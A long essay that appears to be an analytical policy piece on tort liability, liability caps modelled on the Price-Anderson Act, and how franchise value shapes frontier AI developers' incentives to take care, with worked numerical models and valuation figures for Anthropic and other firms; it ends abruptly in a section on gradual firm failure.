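# Future profits as a deterrent: franchise value, equity wipe-out and liability caps for AI developers

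## Liability, insolvency and caps

A liability cap is a legal maximum on the damages a company must pay for one accident. The United States has had one for nuclear power since 1957, and some scholars now want a similar rule for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Supporters argue that no insurer could cover these companies without a cap. Critics answer that a cap would encourage carelessness. Much of the dispute is about whether a cap would change an AI developer's incentives if a disaster would ruin the company anyway.

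The harm falls mostly on third parties, meaning people who are not the company's customers, staff or investors. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of researchers who test a new model by asking it to write a computer worm, which then escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines around the world. The owners of those machines had no contract with the developer, so they could not have bargained for more caution. They must rely on tort law, the body of mostly judge-made law that obliges everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others and lets the injured sue for compensation.

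### How liability deters

Economists call the cost of precautions such as testing, security staff and delayed releases "care". A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will add care until the last dollar reduces expected damages (damages multiplied by the chance of having to pay them) by exactly one dollar. If x is spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and H the total harm, the company chooses x to minimize x + p(x)H, which gives −p′(x)H = 1. Because the company bears the whole harm, this level of care also minimizes the total cost to society.

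Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accident would do $500 billion of harm, that its chance is 2 per cent if the company does nothing, and that every $69 million spent on care halves that chance. A company that must pay for all the harm will spend about $461 million, which lowers the chance to 0.02 per cent. It will stop there because each further dollar spent on care would reduce its expected liability by less than a dollar.

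Courts can apply this pressure through strict liability, which makes the company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, or through negligence, which makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. When the company can afford the damages and courts set the standard of care at the right level, both rules produce the same $461 million of care in the example, because under negligence the company would rather meet the standard than pay damages.

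In practice, several things reduce the damages a company expects to pay, and therefore its incentive to take care. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a victim whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone whose. Cases can take years or decades, most viable claims settle before judgment, and judges sometimes find ways to limit damages they consider enormous.

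### Harm larger than the company

Insolvency weakens deterrence even when the courts work perfectly. A company cannot pay more than it has, and its shareholders do not have to make up the difference. Summers (1983) and Shavell (1986) analysed how this affects a company's behaviour. A company with net assets of $10 billion (what it owns minus what it owes) that faces $500 billion of harm acts as if the harm were $10 billion, because others bear the rest. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. It now minimises x + p(x)·min(H, A), where A is its net assets.

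In the example, the company spends $69 million to halve the risk once, then stops at a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Expected harm is then $5 billion, compared with $100 million for a company that would have to pay for the harm in full. Spending another $390 million or so on care would remove $4.9 billion of expected harm, but the company has no financial reason to do so.

The choice between strict liability and negligence matters once a company could not pay for the full harm. A company that meets a negligence standard owes no damages, so it may find the standard worth meeting even if it could not pay in full. A company with $10 billion in net assets would not, because operating below the standard costs it $69 million in care plus $100 million in expected damages, far less than the $461 million cost of compliance. On the same numbers, compliance becomes cheaper once net assets pass roughly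 $184 billion, whereas strict liability produces full care only if the company could pay the entire $500 billion. A clear negligence standard is therefore more robust to insolvency than strict liability, provided that a court can tell afterwards what reasonable care would have been, which is a demanding condition for a new technology with few settled safety practices.

Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that tort law gives an AI company no financial incentive to take proper care against harms so large that the damages would exceed its capitalisation. They propose adding regulation that applies before any accident happens.

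### The nuclear cap

Congress faced a version of this problem in the 1950s, when it wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines strict liability with compulsory insurance, a fund shared across the industry, and a cap on liability.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public and waive most of their legal defences. A farmer with contaminated land does not have to prove that the operator was careless or identify which supplier made the faulty valve.

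The money comes in two layers. The first is $500 million of insurance per site, the most that commercial insurers will currently sell, according to a later briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2025). This figure was $450 million until the start of 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. If damages exceed the first layer, the owners of all power reactors of 100 megawatts or more cover the excess in equal shares per reactor, up to about $158 million each, wherever the accident happened. They pay this second layer only after an accident, in annual instalments. Together the two layers come to roughly $16.1 billion per incident, which is the limit of the industry's liability.

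If a nuclear reactor accident did $100 billion of damage, insurers would pay the first $500 million and the country's reactor owners would together pay about $15.6 billion more. Victims would bear the remaining $84 billion or so unless taxpayers covered it. The owner of the failed reactor would pay the same levy per reactor as every other owner, so its own bill for damages would be a small fraction of the total liability cap. Its shareholders may lose much more from a fall in the share price than from the damages the company pays.

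Congress had two reasons to accept a cap on each nuclear licensee's liability. The first was that it helped encourage private investment in commercial nuclear power, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The second was that it made the risk easier to insure. An insurer can promise only what it can pay, and it has little past data for pricing accidents that almost never happen. If the possible claim has no upper limit, the insurer will either refuse coverage or charge a premium that few can afford. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) makes the same case for AI, and adds that a cap set well above what a developer could pay gives up little deterrence.

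Compulsory insurance also provides some of the deterrence that the threat of bankruptcy fails to provide. A judgment-proof company can ignore a loss that it will never pay, but it still has to pay this year's premium. Insurers have reason to inspect the plants they cover because their own money is at risk. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells this cover, sends specialised engineers to inspect reactors and shares its reports and recommendations with the owners. It is hard to judge how much of this would carry over to AI, since nobody yet has decades of engineering practice to inspect a model against.

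The standard objection to any cap is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) states that "the cap on liability does not limit the actual risk of harm". In the model, the most a company can lose under a cap K is the smallest of H, A and K. A cap of $16 billion changes nothing for the company with $10 billion of net assets, because it would be bankrupt before the cap applied. With a cap of $1 billion, the first $69 million of care would save only $10 million in expected damages, so the company would spend nothing on care. On the textbook account, a cap reduces care only when it is lower than the company's net assets.

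### Liability for AI developers in the United States

AI developers are not subject to any equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act's strict liability or its cap. Ordinary tort law applies to them, and Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while norms of reasonable practice are still forming. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents on how careful developers must be, or on how to divide liability between the company that built a model and the business that deployed it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the best available doctrine but warns that the prospect of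 lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models.

The Trump administration has nonetheless centred its approach on liability and refused to limit it. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged the House Financial Services Committee not to give AI companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He repeated the refusal on CNBC on 21 September and said that the companies "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

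The companies' public requests that month were narrower than Bessent described. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a waiver for certain conversations about safety while the industry worked out voluntary standards, not a limit on damages for accidents. An Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI, which OpenAI supported according to Bracken, is closer to Bessent's description.

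In Congress most of the movement has been towards wider liability:

- The CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct), which Representative Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.
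- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking incidents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction on 1 October. For developers the test is whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so the bill stays closer to negligence than Trahan's draft does.
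- The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and so open them to product-liability claims, as Senator Hawley's office announced in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.
- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted in mid-September that the senators had published no text.

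The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would treat frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity whenever it causes catastrophic harm. Developers would be strictly liable and could not argue in their defence that the AI model "acted on its own".

These proposals would make developers pay for more accidents. For the largest disasters, though, the developer's ability to pay limits how much victims can recover, and a stricter liability rule does not increase that ability. The Future of Life Institute's draft partly addresses this problem by making all frontier developers in a model's chain of development jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect the full sum from any one of them, which helps if at least one has enough money.

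### The missing asset

Every calculation so far has measured what a company can lose by its net assets, which leaves out most of what shareholders in a leading AI developer could lose. Most of the share price reflects profits that the company has yet to earn, and a disaster that closes the company wipes out those profits along with its buildings and cash. Economists call the present value of such profits, above a normal return, franchise value. Van der Merwe and colleagues leave it unclear whether to count this value, referring to a company's "financial resources" in one sentence and its "capitalization" in the next. The two might be close for an old manufacturer, but for an AI developer they can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. In the worked example, a company with that much more to lose cuts the risk nearly a hundredfold instead of halving it once. Whether a liability cap matters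 then depends on how much the expected profits are worth, and on whether a disaster would destroy them even if the company paid no damages.

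## What expected future profits are worth, and how they compare with AI developers' assets

Franchise value is the present value of expected profits above a normal return. The idea comes from the study of banks, where economists also call it charter value. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, point out that most companies in competitive markets cannot earn such profits for long, because rivals push prices down until revenue just covers costs. To keep earning them, a company needs something that holds rivals off, such as better technology, scarce talent or rules that keep competitors out.

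In symbols, franchise value is

F = Σ E[Πₜ − r·Cₜ₋₁] / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over all future years t = 1, 2, 3, …

Here Πₜ is profit in year t, Cₜ₋₁ is the capital in the business at the start of that year, and r is the annual return investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. E is the average over all possible futures, including those in which the company fails.

The company in the earlier example has net assets of $10 billion. If r is 10 per cent, a normal profit is $1 billion a year. If investors expect $41 billion a year indefinitely, the excess is $40 billion a year, and its present value is $40 billion divided by 0.10, or $400 billion. The owners' stake is then worth $410 billion, of which net assets make up less than 3 per cent. If the excess profits start five years later, their present value falls to about $248 billion, and if there is also only a one-in-four chance that they ever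 arrive, it falls to about $62 billion.

The formula leaves out the normal return because the owners have already paid for it. If a $10 billion business would only ever have earned the normal return of $1 billion a year, an owner who loses it has lost $10 billion. Adding the $1 billion a year would count the same money twice.

Revenue is a poor guide to franchise value. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. How much those sales are worth to the owners, if anything, depends on how far revenue eventually exceeds the cost of computing.

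Accounting goodwill covers only franchise value that a company has bought. When one company acquires another for more than the book value of its assets, the buyer records the difference as goodwill. The franchise value that a company builds for itself never appears on its balance sheet. Liquidation value is what the assets would fetch in a sale after the company closed. It includes expected profits only if a buyer could go on earning them, which depends on what survives bankruptcy.

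### Estimating it from a share price

Economists can't observe expected profits directly, so they infer them by subtraction. Demsetz and colleagues define franchise value as a company's market value minus its replacement cost, the cost of rebuilding it today. For a bank, they estimate the market value of its assets by adding its debts to the market value of its shares, and the replacement cost by subtracting goodwill from the book value of its assets. Franchise value is therefore the market value of the bank's shares minus its net assets, excluding goodwill.

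Demsetz and colleagues compare banks of different sizes using Tobin's q, the market value of a bank's assets divided by their replacement cost. In their example, a bank whose assets have a market value of $520 million and a replacement cost of $500 million has a franchise value of $20 million and a q of 1.04. A bank with the same franchise value and $1 billion of assets has a q of 1.02. The ratio is useful for studying whether banks with more to lose take fewer risks. For deterrence against a disaster of a given size, the dollar amount of franchise value matters more, because a small company can have a very high q and still have little to lose.

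Market value and book value can both mislead. Book value is an especially poor measure of an AI developer's assets, because accounting rules make companies treat most research spending as a cost in the year they incur it. A model that cost $5 billion to develop may therefore add almost nothing to the balance sheet, although a rival would have to spend heavily to reproduce it. Market value minus book value then overstates franchise value in the strict sense, because part of the difference is the cost of replacing the model. Replacement cost would be a better measure than book value, but no one knows what it is.

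This error hardly matters to the owners. If a disaster makes their shares worthless, they lose the whole market value, regardless of how it divides between assets and expected profits. The division matters more to victims, who can collect far more easily from cash the company already has than from profits it is expected to make.

Errors in the market price are more serious, because they change the size of the whole stake. Trades in a small fraction of a company's shares set the price, which also includes anything the owners gain by leaving losses to others. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, observe that a belief that the government will rescue very large banks may raise their charter value. An AI developer's shares should likewise be worth more if investors expect third parties to bear most of the cost of a disaster, so weak liability would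 itself create some of the stake that is supposed to make up for it.

Private companies have no daily share price, so the usual estimate of their value is the price per share in the last funding round multiplied by the total number of shares. This estimate can be too high if the new investors negotiated better terms than existing shareholders have, and it goes out of date quickly.

### What the leading developers have to lose

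Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The company held $131.65 billion in cash and marketable securities on 30 June, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that was investors' money, as Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

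The share offering roughly doubled the June figure. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and received, before costs, about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a simultaneous private sale to seven business partners (Anthropic 2026). *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran 2026) notes that the company's accounts showed little investment in computing equipment, so it had few other large assets to count. Adding the proceeds of both sales to the June figure puts net assets after the offering at roughly $250 billion.

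That estimate may be somewhat high. It counts the company's convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) as shares, following Mowshowitz's view that they have in effect converted. It also leaves out $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom, which cover Anthropic's chip rent at 9 per cent interest (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Subtracting the full $42 billion would lower net assets to about $208 billion.

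The table compares this with other developers, in billions of dollars. For Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta, it uses rounded figures from their annual accounts and share prices on the same dates. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026 after raising $122 billion, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026). OpenAI published no balance sheet with that round so, purely for illustration, the table uses the $122 billion as its net assets.

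| Company and date | Value of the company | Net assets | Cash and securities | Debt | Profit or loss | Share of value beyond net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 1,750 | about 250 | about 250 | 42 (Broadcom notes) | −104 (January to September 2026) | 86% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 852 | 122 (assumed) | – | – | – | 86% |
| Alphabet, December 2025 | 3,800 | 415 | 127 | 47 | +132 (2025) | 89% |
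| Microsoft, June 2025 | 3,700 | 344 | 95 | 43 | +102 (year to June 2025) | 91% |
| Meta, December 2025 | 1,670 | 217 | 82 | 59 | +60 (2025) | 87% |

Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss over the first nine months of the year is an accounting effect of the company's rising value. As that value rose, so did the value of the shares it had promised to holders of its convertible notes, and it had to record the increase as a loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year and $23.3 billion in the third quarter. The operating loss over the same nine months was only about $1.3 billion.

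At the end of June, before the offering, it also held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Critics who picture an AI developer as a start-up with nothing to seize are therefore out of date. Even so, $250 billion is only half of the $500 billion harm in the earlier example, while the $1.75 trillion stake is three and a half times that harm.

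The remaining $1.5 trillion depends on profits that Anthropic has barely begun to earn. At a 10 per cent return, Anthropic would have to earn $150 billion a year above a normal profit, starting now and continuing indefinitely, to justify that value. Alphabet's entire profit in 2025 was $132 billion. If Anthropic's excess profits start only in five years, they would have to be about $240 billion a year.

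A healthy company can turn some of these expected profits into cash by selling new shares. Anthropic raised its $117.6 billion by selling about 8 per cent of the company. Net assets therefore understate what a developer could pay after a moderate accident. But after a disaster that ended investors' confidence, selling the same shares might raise very little.

The stake is also a poor measure of what the people in charge would lose. At Anthropic, a single special share gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust holds another special class of share that elects a majority of the board. Neither class carries any right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders may also have a great deal of money in ordinary shares, but the trustees are there because they have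 no financial interest in the company.

### A few very good futures

A valuation of $1.75 trillion is an average over possible outcomes, so investors may think Anthropic will probably be worth much less. For example, the valuation could reflect a one-in-ten chance that the company will be worth about $15 trillion and a nine-in-ten chance that it will be worth no more than the $250 billion it now has in cash.

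Published estimates are nearly this far apart. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion before the offering, assuming its annual revenue would approach $1 trillion by 2036. His revenue estimates for that year ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best, according to a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the research firm New Constructs thought the company might be worth $144 billion. The firm calculated that a valuation of $2 trillion would require profits twice those of the chip maker Nvidia by 2035.

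Anthropic has encouraged investors to think about the best cases by telling them that its potential market was worth $30 trillion, according to *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026). In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Phalippou (2026) doubts that anyone can forecast the industry even five years ahead, and argues that the inputs to such valuations usually matter far more than the mathematics. That is a fair criticism of any precise figure, but the owners could still lose real money. Someone who could sell a share for $97 today loses $97 if it becomes worthless tomorrow, whether or not the price was sensible.

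The spread of outcomes matters more as time passes. An owner deciding how carefully to test a model this month stands to lose the average franchise value across all the possible outcomes. When the company releases a model several years from now, investors will know much more about which outcome to expect. In the one-in-ten case, the owners will have far more to lose than they do now. In the other nine, they will already have lost most of their franchise value, but the company may still have a model capable of causing a disaster. A deterrent that looks enormous on average could therefore be modest in most of the futures in which someone has to rely on it.

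### How quickly the stake can change

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) used mid-2025 valuations of about $60 billion for Anthropic and $300 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's valuation reached $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion by June, according to Fortune (2026). The first day's trading then took it to $1.75 trillion, about 29 times the figure Trout used roughly a year and a half earlier. The owners' whole stake went from about an eighth of a potential $500 billion harm to more than three times that amount. Arguments about deterrence that relied on the earlier valuation would now need redoing, and those that rely on the later one could soon need redoing too.

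The next large change could be downward. Terrats (2026) reports in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that the shares fell below their offer price within a week, which implies a value of less than $1.5 trillion. According to a later *Fortune* report, they were about 45 per cent above the offer price by 4 December, for a value of nearly $2.2 trillion. The value of the owners' stake had changed by about $700 billion in less than three weeks, without any accident.

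A fall by half could come from ordinary commercial trouble. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the two quarters, according to Nolan. Damodaran adds that some business customers have moved to cheaper open models, and that the five largest customers provide a quarter of revenue. Each of these can reduce what the company's owners would lose in a disaster without making its models safer.

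Fixed spending commitments make the swings larger. Anthropic has agreed to purchases and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Rijo. Most of this is a promise to pay for future services, so it does not appear as debt in the table, but Anthropic will have to pay it even if the customers it expects do not come. As an invented example, suppose investors expect future revenue with a present value of $5 trillion and costs of $3.5 trillion, which leaves $1.5 trillion for the owners. If revenue turns out 15 per cent lower and the company cannot reduce its costs, the owners' share falls by half.

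The deterrent depends on how much a company's owners have to lose when it decides whether to take a risk, and by then its models may be both more dangerous and more profitable. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI development, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic's amended filing added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its safety policy. If such systems produce most of the expected profits, the owners will have the most to lose just when an accident could do the most harm. That would give them a reason to avoid accidents, but holding such a system back could also cost them much of the same franchise value.

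A developer that falls behind may lose its best customers and most of its market value but still have a model that could write a destructive computer worm. Its franchise value would be lowest when it was short of money for testing and security. Its market value today would therefore be a poor guide to how much care it would take after falling behind.

### Specialists and conglomerates

Expected profits account for between 86 and 91 per cent of the value of each of the five companies, as the last column of the table shows, but those profits come from very different sources. Almost all of Anthropic's depend on its AI models and on customers' trust in them. Alphabet also has search advertising, YouTube and a cloud business, Microsoft has Windows and office software, and Meta has its social networks.

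Suppose that AI models account for a tenth of Alphabet's franchise value of about $3.4 trillion. A disaster that closed only that part of the business would cost its shareholders $340 billion. That is much less than Anthropic's shareholders would lose if Anthropic closed, even though Alphabet is worth more than twice as much. Nobody can separate the models' value exactly from that of the rest of the business, because Alphabet has built them into search and its other products, and a scandal over one product could drive customers away from the others.

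Court-ordered damages threaten the other nine tenths more than a loss of trust does. Alphabet could plausibly pay $500 billion in damages over several years from its assets, borrowing and profits of more than $130 billion a year. Its owners would bear that loss, so ordinary liability gives them a strong reason to take care even if the advertising business would survive a scandal. A specialised developer, by contrast, might be unable to pay such damages in full, but a collapse of trust in its models could destroy almost all the value of its owners' stake.

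Some conglomerates also own stakes in the specialists. According to Fortune, Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic when it valued its stake at roughly $74 billion, based on the February valuation. Google and Microsoft bought shares in the November private sale. If Anthropic failed after a disaster, these investors could lose the current value of their stakes, which may be many times what they paid. As shareholders, they would not normally owe the victims anything more.

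## How fear of losing future profits changes the care a firm takes

In the earlier example, a company with $10 billion of net assets ignored any harm beyond that sum. To count its franchise value too, replace the harm in the formula with L, the amount its owners lose if an accident happens. The company then chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x)L

where p(x) is again the chance of an accident. How L relates to the harm H depends on what the company can do when it receives a bill larger than its assets.

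### Three measures of the owners' loss

In this example, a company has net assets (A) of $10 billion and franchise value (F) of $90 billion, so its owners' total stake is $100 billion. All the example's numbers are illustrative.

In the textbook account of the judgment-proof company, the owners' loss L is the smaller of the harm H and the company's present assets A, so L = min(H, A). If the company has only $10 billion in assets, its owners lose $10 billion whether an accident does $20 billion or $500 billion of harm.

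A company that can borrow or sell shares against its future profits can pay a larger bill. If it is worth $100 billion, it can meet a $20 billion bill by selling a fifth of itself to new investors. The old owners keep four fifths of a company still worth $100 billion, so they lose $20 billion. They will pay this way until the bill exceeds the company's value, A + F, so their loss is L = min(H, A + F). *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) models a hazardous firm in this way. Its shareholders pay for any accident that costs less than the firm's market value, and let the firm go bankrupt if the accident costs more.

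The last possibility is that nobody will lend to the company or buy its shares after an accident. If the harm is at most $10 billion, the company pays and carries on. If the harm is $20 billion, the company cannot raise the missing $10 billion, so the owners lose the whole $100 billion. L equals H when H is no more than A, and A + F otherwise. Gilpatric and Butler, in *Debt Matters*, start from a similar case, in which resolving a default costs so much that a firm does better to close and give up all its future profits.

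In this example, the chance of an accident is p(x) = 0.02e⁻ˣ, where x is spending on care in billions of dollars. Without any care the chance is 2 per cent, and each $693 million of care halves it, which makes care ten times as expensive as in the earlier example. The company stops spending when p(x) = 1/L, and spends nothing if L is below $50 billion. The table gives the results in billions of dollars and compares them with those for a company that always pays for the full harm.

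| Company | Owners' loss, H = 20 | Care | Chance of accident | Owners' loss, H = 500 | Care | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses present assets only | 10 | 0 | 2% | 10 | 0 | 2% |
| Can raise money | 20 | 0 | 2% | 100 | 0.69 | 1% |
| Cannot raise money | 100 | 0.69 | 1% | 100 | 0.69 | 1% |
| Pays for all harm | 20 | 0 | 2% | 500 | 2.30 | 0.2% |

A company rarely knows in advance whether investors would rescue it. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of rescue, its owners expect to lose $60 billion in the $20 billion accident, and it will spend about $182 million on care. A liability cap can also change L, and the size of the change depends on which of these companies the cap applies to.

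### Too much care and too little

The company that cannot raise money spends $693 million to halve the chance of a $20 billion accident. That lowers the expected harm to others from $400 million to $200 million, so on this measure the company spends $493 million too much. The owners spend that much to protect their own $90 billion of future profits, most of which the accident victims would never have received.

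Whether this extra care is wasteful for society depends on what happens to the business when the company closes. Society loses little if rivals take over the customers and earn the same profits, but it loses more if nobody can replace the company's products. In the example, the extra care would pay for itself only if closure cost society about $49 billion on top of the harm from the accident.

For the $500 billion accident, the same $693 million of care is far too little. Spending another $1.6 billion would lower the chance of the accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent and remove $4 billion of expected harm. A company that counted only its present assets would leave the chance at 2 per cent, so franchise value still halves the risk, but full responsibility for the harm would cut it to a tenth.

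A company that cannot raise money takes too much care to prevent some accidents that do less harm than its owners' stake, and too little to prevent those that do more. If the stake is $100 billion, the owners take the right amount of care to prevent a $100 billion accident, because it costs them exactly what it costs everyone else. In this model, a company that can raise money is never too careful, because its owners never lose more than the harm, but it also takes too little care once the harm exceeds the stake.

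Anthropic has net assets of about $250 billion and had a first-day market value of $1.75 trillion. In a $500 billion accident, its owners would lose $500 billion if the company could raise the $250 billion that its net assets didn't cover, and $1.75 trillion if it couldn't. Either way, they would lose at least as much as the victims, provided that the victims could prove their case and the people in charge acted in the owners' interest. The model predicts too little care only for accidents that do more than $1.75 trillion of harm.

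As the potential loss L grows, each extra dollar of it adds less to spending on care. Every doubling of L adds the same $693 million of care and halves the remaining risk, whether L rises from $100 billion to $200 billion or from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. This follows from the assumption that each halving of the risk costs the same. If the cheap precautions run out and later halvings cost more, a given increase in L will reduce the risk by less.

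The owners' loss can also differ greatly from what the company can pay. The company that cannot raise money has $10 billion to pay with, but its owners lose $100 billion if the bill exceeds that. They have a strong reason to prevent the accident, even though most of what they lose would not go to victims. An article in Lawfare describes AI companies' liability as effectively capped at their ability to pay, and argues that they have no financial incentive to take responsibility for risk beyond that point. That is correct for a company whose owners lose only present assets, but not for one whose owners also lose large future profits.

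### Past the point of ruin

So far we have assumed that the company can change only the chance of an accident. But many precautions limit the damage after something has gone wrong. A developer can prepare to shut down a model quickly, keep records that help others find the cause, or warn the owners of vulnerable computers as soon as it discovers a leak.

Suppose such preparation would reduce the harm from $500 billion to $200 billion. With a 1 per cent chance of the accident, that reduction is worth $3 billion to potential victims but nothing to the owners, who would lose the whole $100 billion in either case. The owners would gain from preparation only if it brought the harm below the point at which the company fails.

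Close to that point, the incentive can be extremely strong. If the company cannot raise money, preparation that cuts the harm from $15 billion to $9 billion saves its owners $91 billion if an accident happens. At a 1 per cent chance of an accident, the owners would pay up to $910 million for that preparation, although it reduces the expected harm by only $60 million.

The same problem affects which accidents a company tries to prevent. Suppose one flaw could cause $110 billion of harm and another $5 trillion, and the smaller accident is slightly more likely. If halving either chance costs the same, owners with a $100 billion stake will work on the smaller accident first, since either accident would wipe them out. Economists who study crime call this a loss of marginal deterrence. An offender who already faces the maximum penalty has no further legal reason to avoid a worse offence.

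Before an accident, the owners have a business to protect, so reducing the chance of disaster is worth money to them. That incentive can disappear once an accident has begun. If they learn that their model has already done enough damage to ruin the company, they have no financial reason to pay for containment. They may even prefer to spend the remaining money on a long-shot attempt to save the business. Conscience, the threat of prison, or other concerns could still move them, but fear of losing future profits could not, because those profits would already be gone.

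### An $800 billion company and $5 trillion of harm

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has applied this reasoning to Anthropic. He imagines a criminal using one of its models in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when the company is worth $800 billion. The attack would make the company insolvent many times over, so Ball concludes that Anthropic has "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes if doing so is costly today.

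Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes this passage and replies that the incentive is real but too small. Baker assumes the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which makes avoiding it worth $500 million to society. Baker puts the company's maximum loss at $400 billion, so avoiding the attack is worth only $40 million to the company, less than a tenth as much.

In a more realistic version, the first dollars of safety spending reduce the risk most. Baker's figures imply that every $20 million spent cuts the probability of the attack to a tenth of what it was. The company spends $13.3 million, but $35.2 million would be best for society. By those figures, about $109 million of expected harm would remain after the company's spending, although Baker gives $122 million.

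The $400 billion figure needs correcting. Baker chose it because much of the company's $800 billion market value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis, so a bill for half that value would be enough to bankrupt it. But, as Baker also says, the company would then be worth nothing, so its owners would have lost all $800 billion. The $400 billion is the bill at which the company fails. It lies between the two cases in the model because this company can raise some money against its future profits, but not their full value.

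If the owners stand to lose the whole $800 billion, avoiding the attack is worth $80 million to them. The company would spend about $19 million on prevention and leave $54 million of expected harm. At the November valuation of $1.75 trillion, it would spend about $26 million and leave $25 million. The larger stake closes much of the gap, but the company still spends about $9 million less than society would want.

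Ball and Baker are partly answering different questions. The owners of an $800 billion company gain a great deal if the attack never happens, but nothing if it does $2 trillion of damage instead of $5 trillion. Ball's phrase "little incentive" therefore describes their incentive to limit the size of a ruinous accident much better than their incentive to reduce the chance of one.

The dollar amounts also depend heavily on the assumed probability. At 1 in 10,000, even an $800 billion loss justifies only a small safety budget for a company that took in $17 billion in a quarter. At 1 in 100, avoiding the attack would be worth $8 billion to the owners and $50 billion to society. The owners' share of the benefit would still be 16 per cent, but $8 billion would pay for a much larger safety programme. The company acts on its own estimate of the probability, so overconfident managers could spend too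 little even when the owners have a great deal to lose.

Baker also considers what happens if regulation makes up the difference. Safety spending that a regulator requires may be less effective per dollar than spending a company chooses. In one of Baker's scenarios, required spending is half as effective, which raises both the cost and the expected damage. If Baker is right, what owners spend on safety to protect their own profits has some advantage over the same spending required by a regulator.

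### Failure by degrees

Gilpatric and Butler think most failing firms do not lose everything suddenly. Financial trouble costs a company money well before it defaults. Travellers avoid booking with a struggling airline, suppliers want cash in advance, and good staff are harder to hire. Default often does not end the business, because creditors may agree to wait for their money or a bankruptcy court may let the company reorganise.

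In the model, the share of future profits that a firm keeps rises smoothly with its current profit, slowly when the firm is deep in trouble, quickly around the point of danger, and slowly again when the firm is healthy. This S-shaped curve affects how much risk the firm will take, even if the people running it neither seek nor avoid risk for its own sake.

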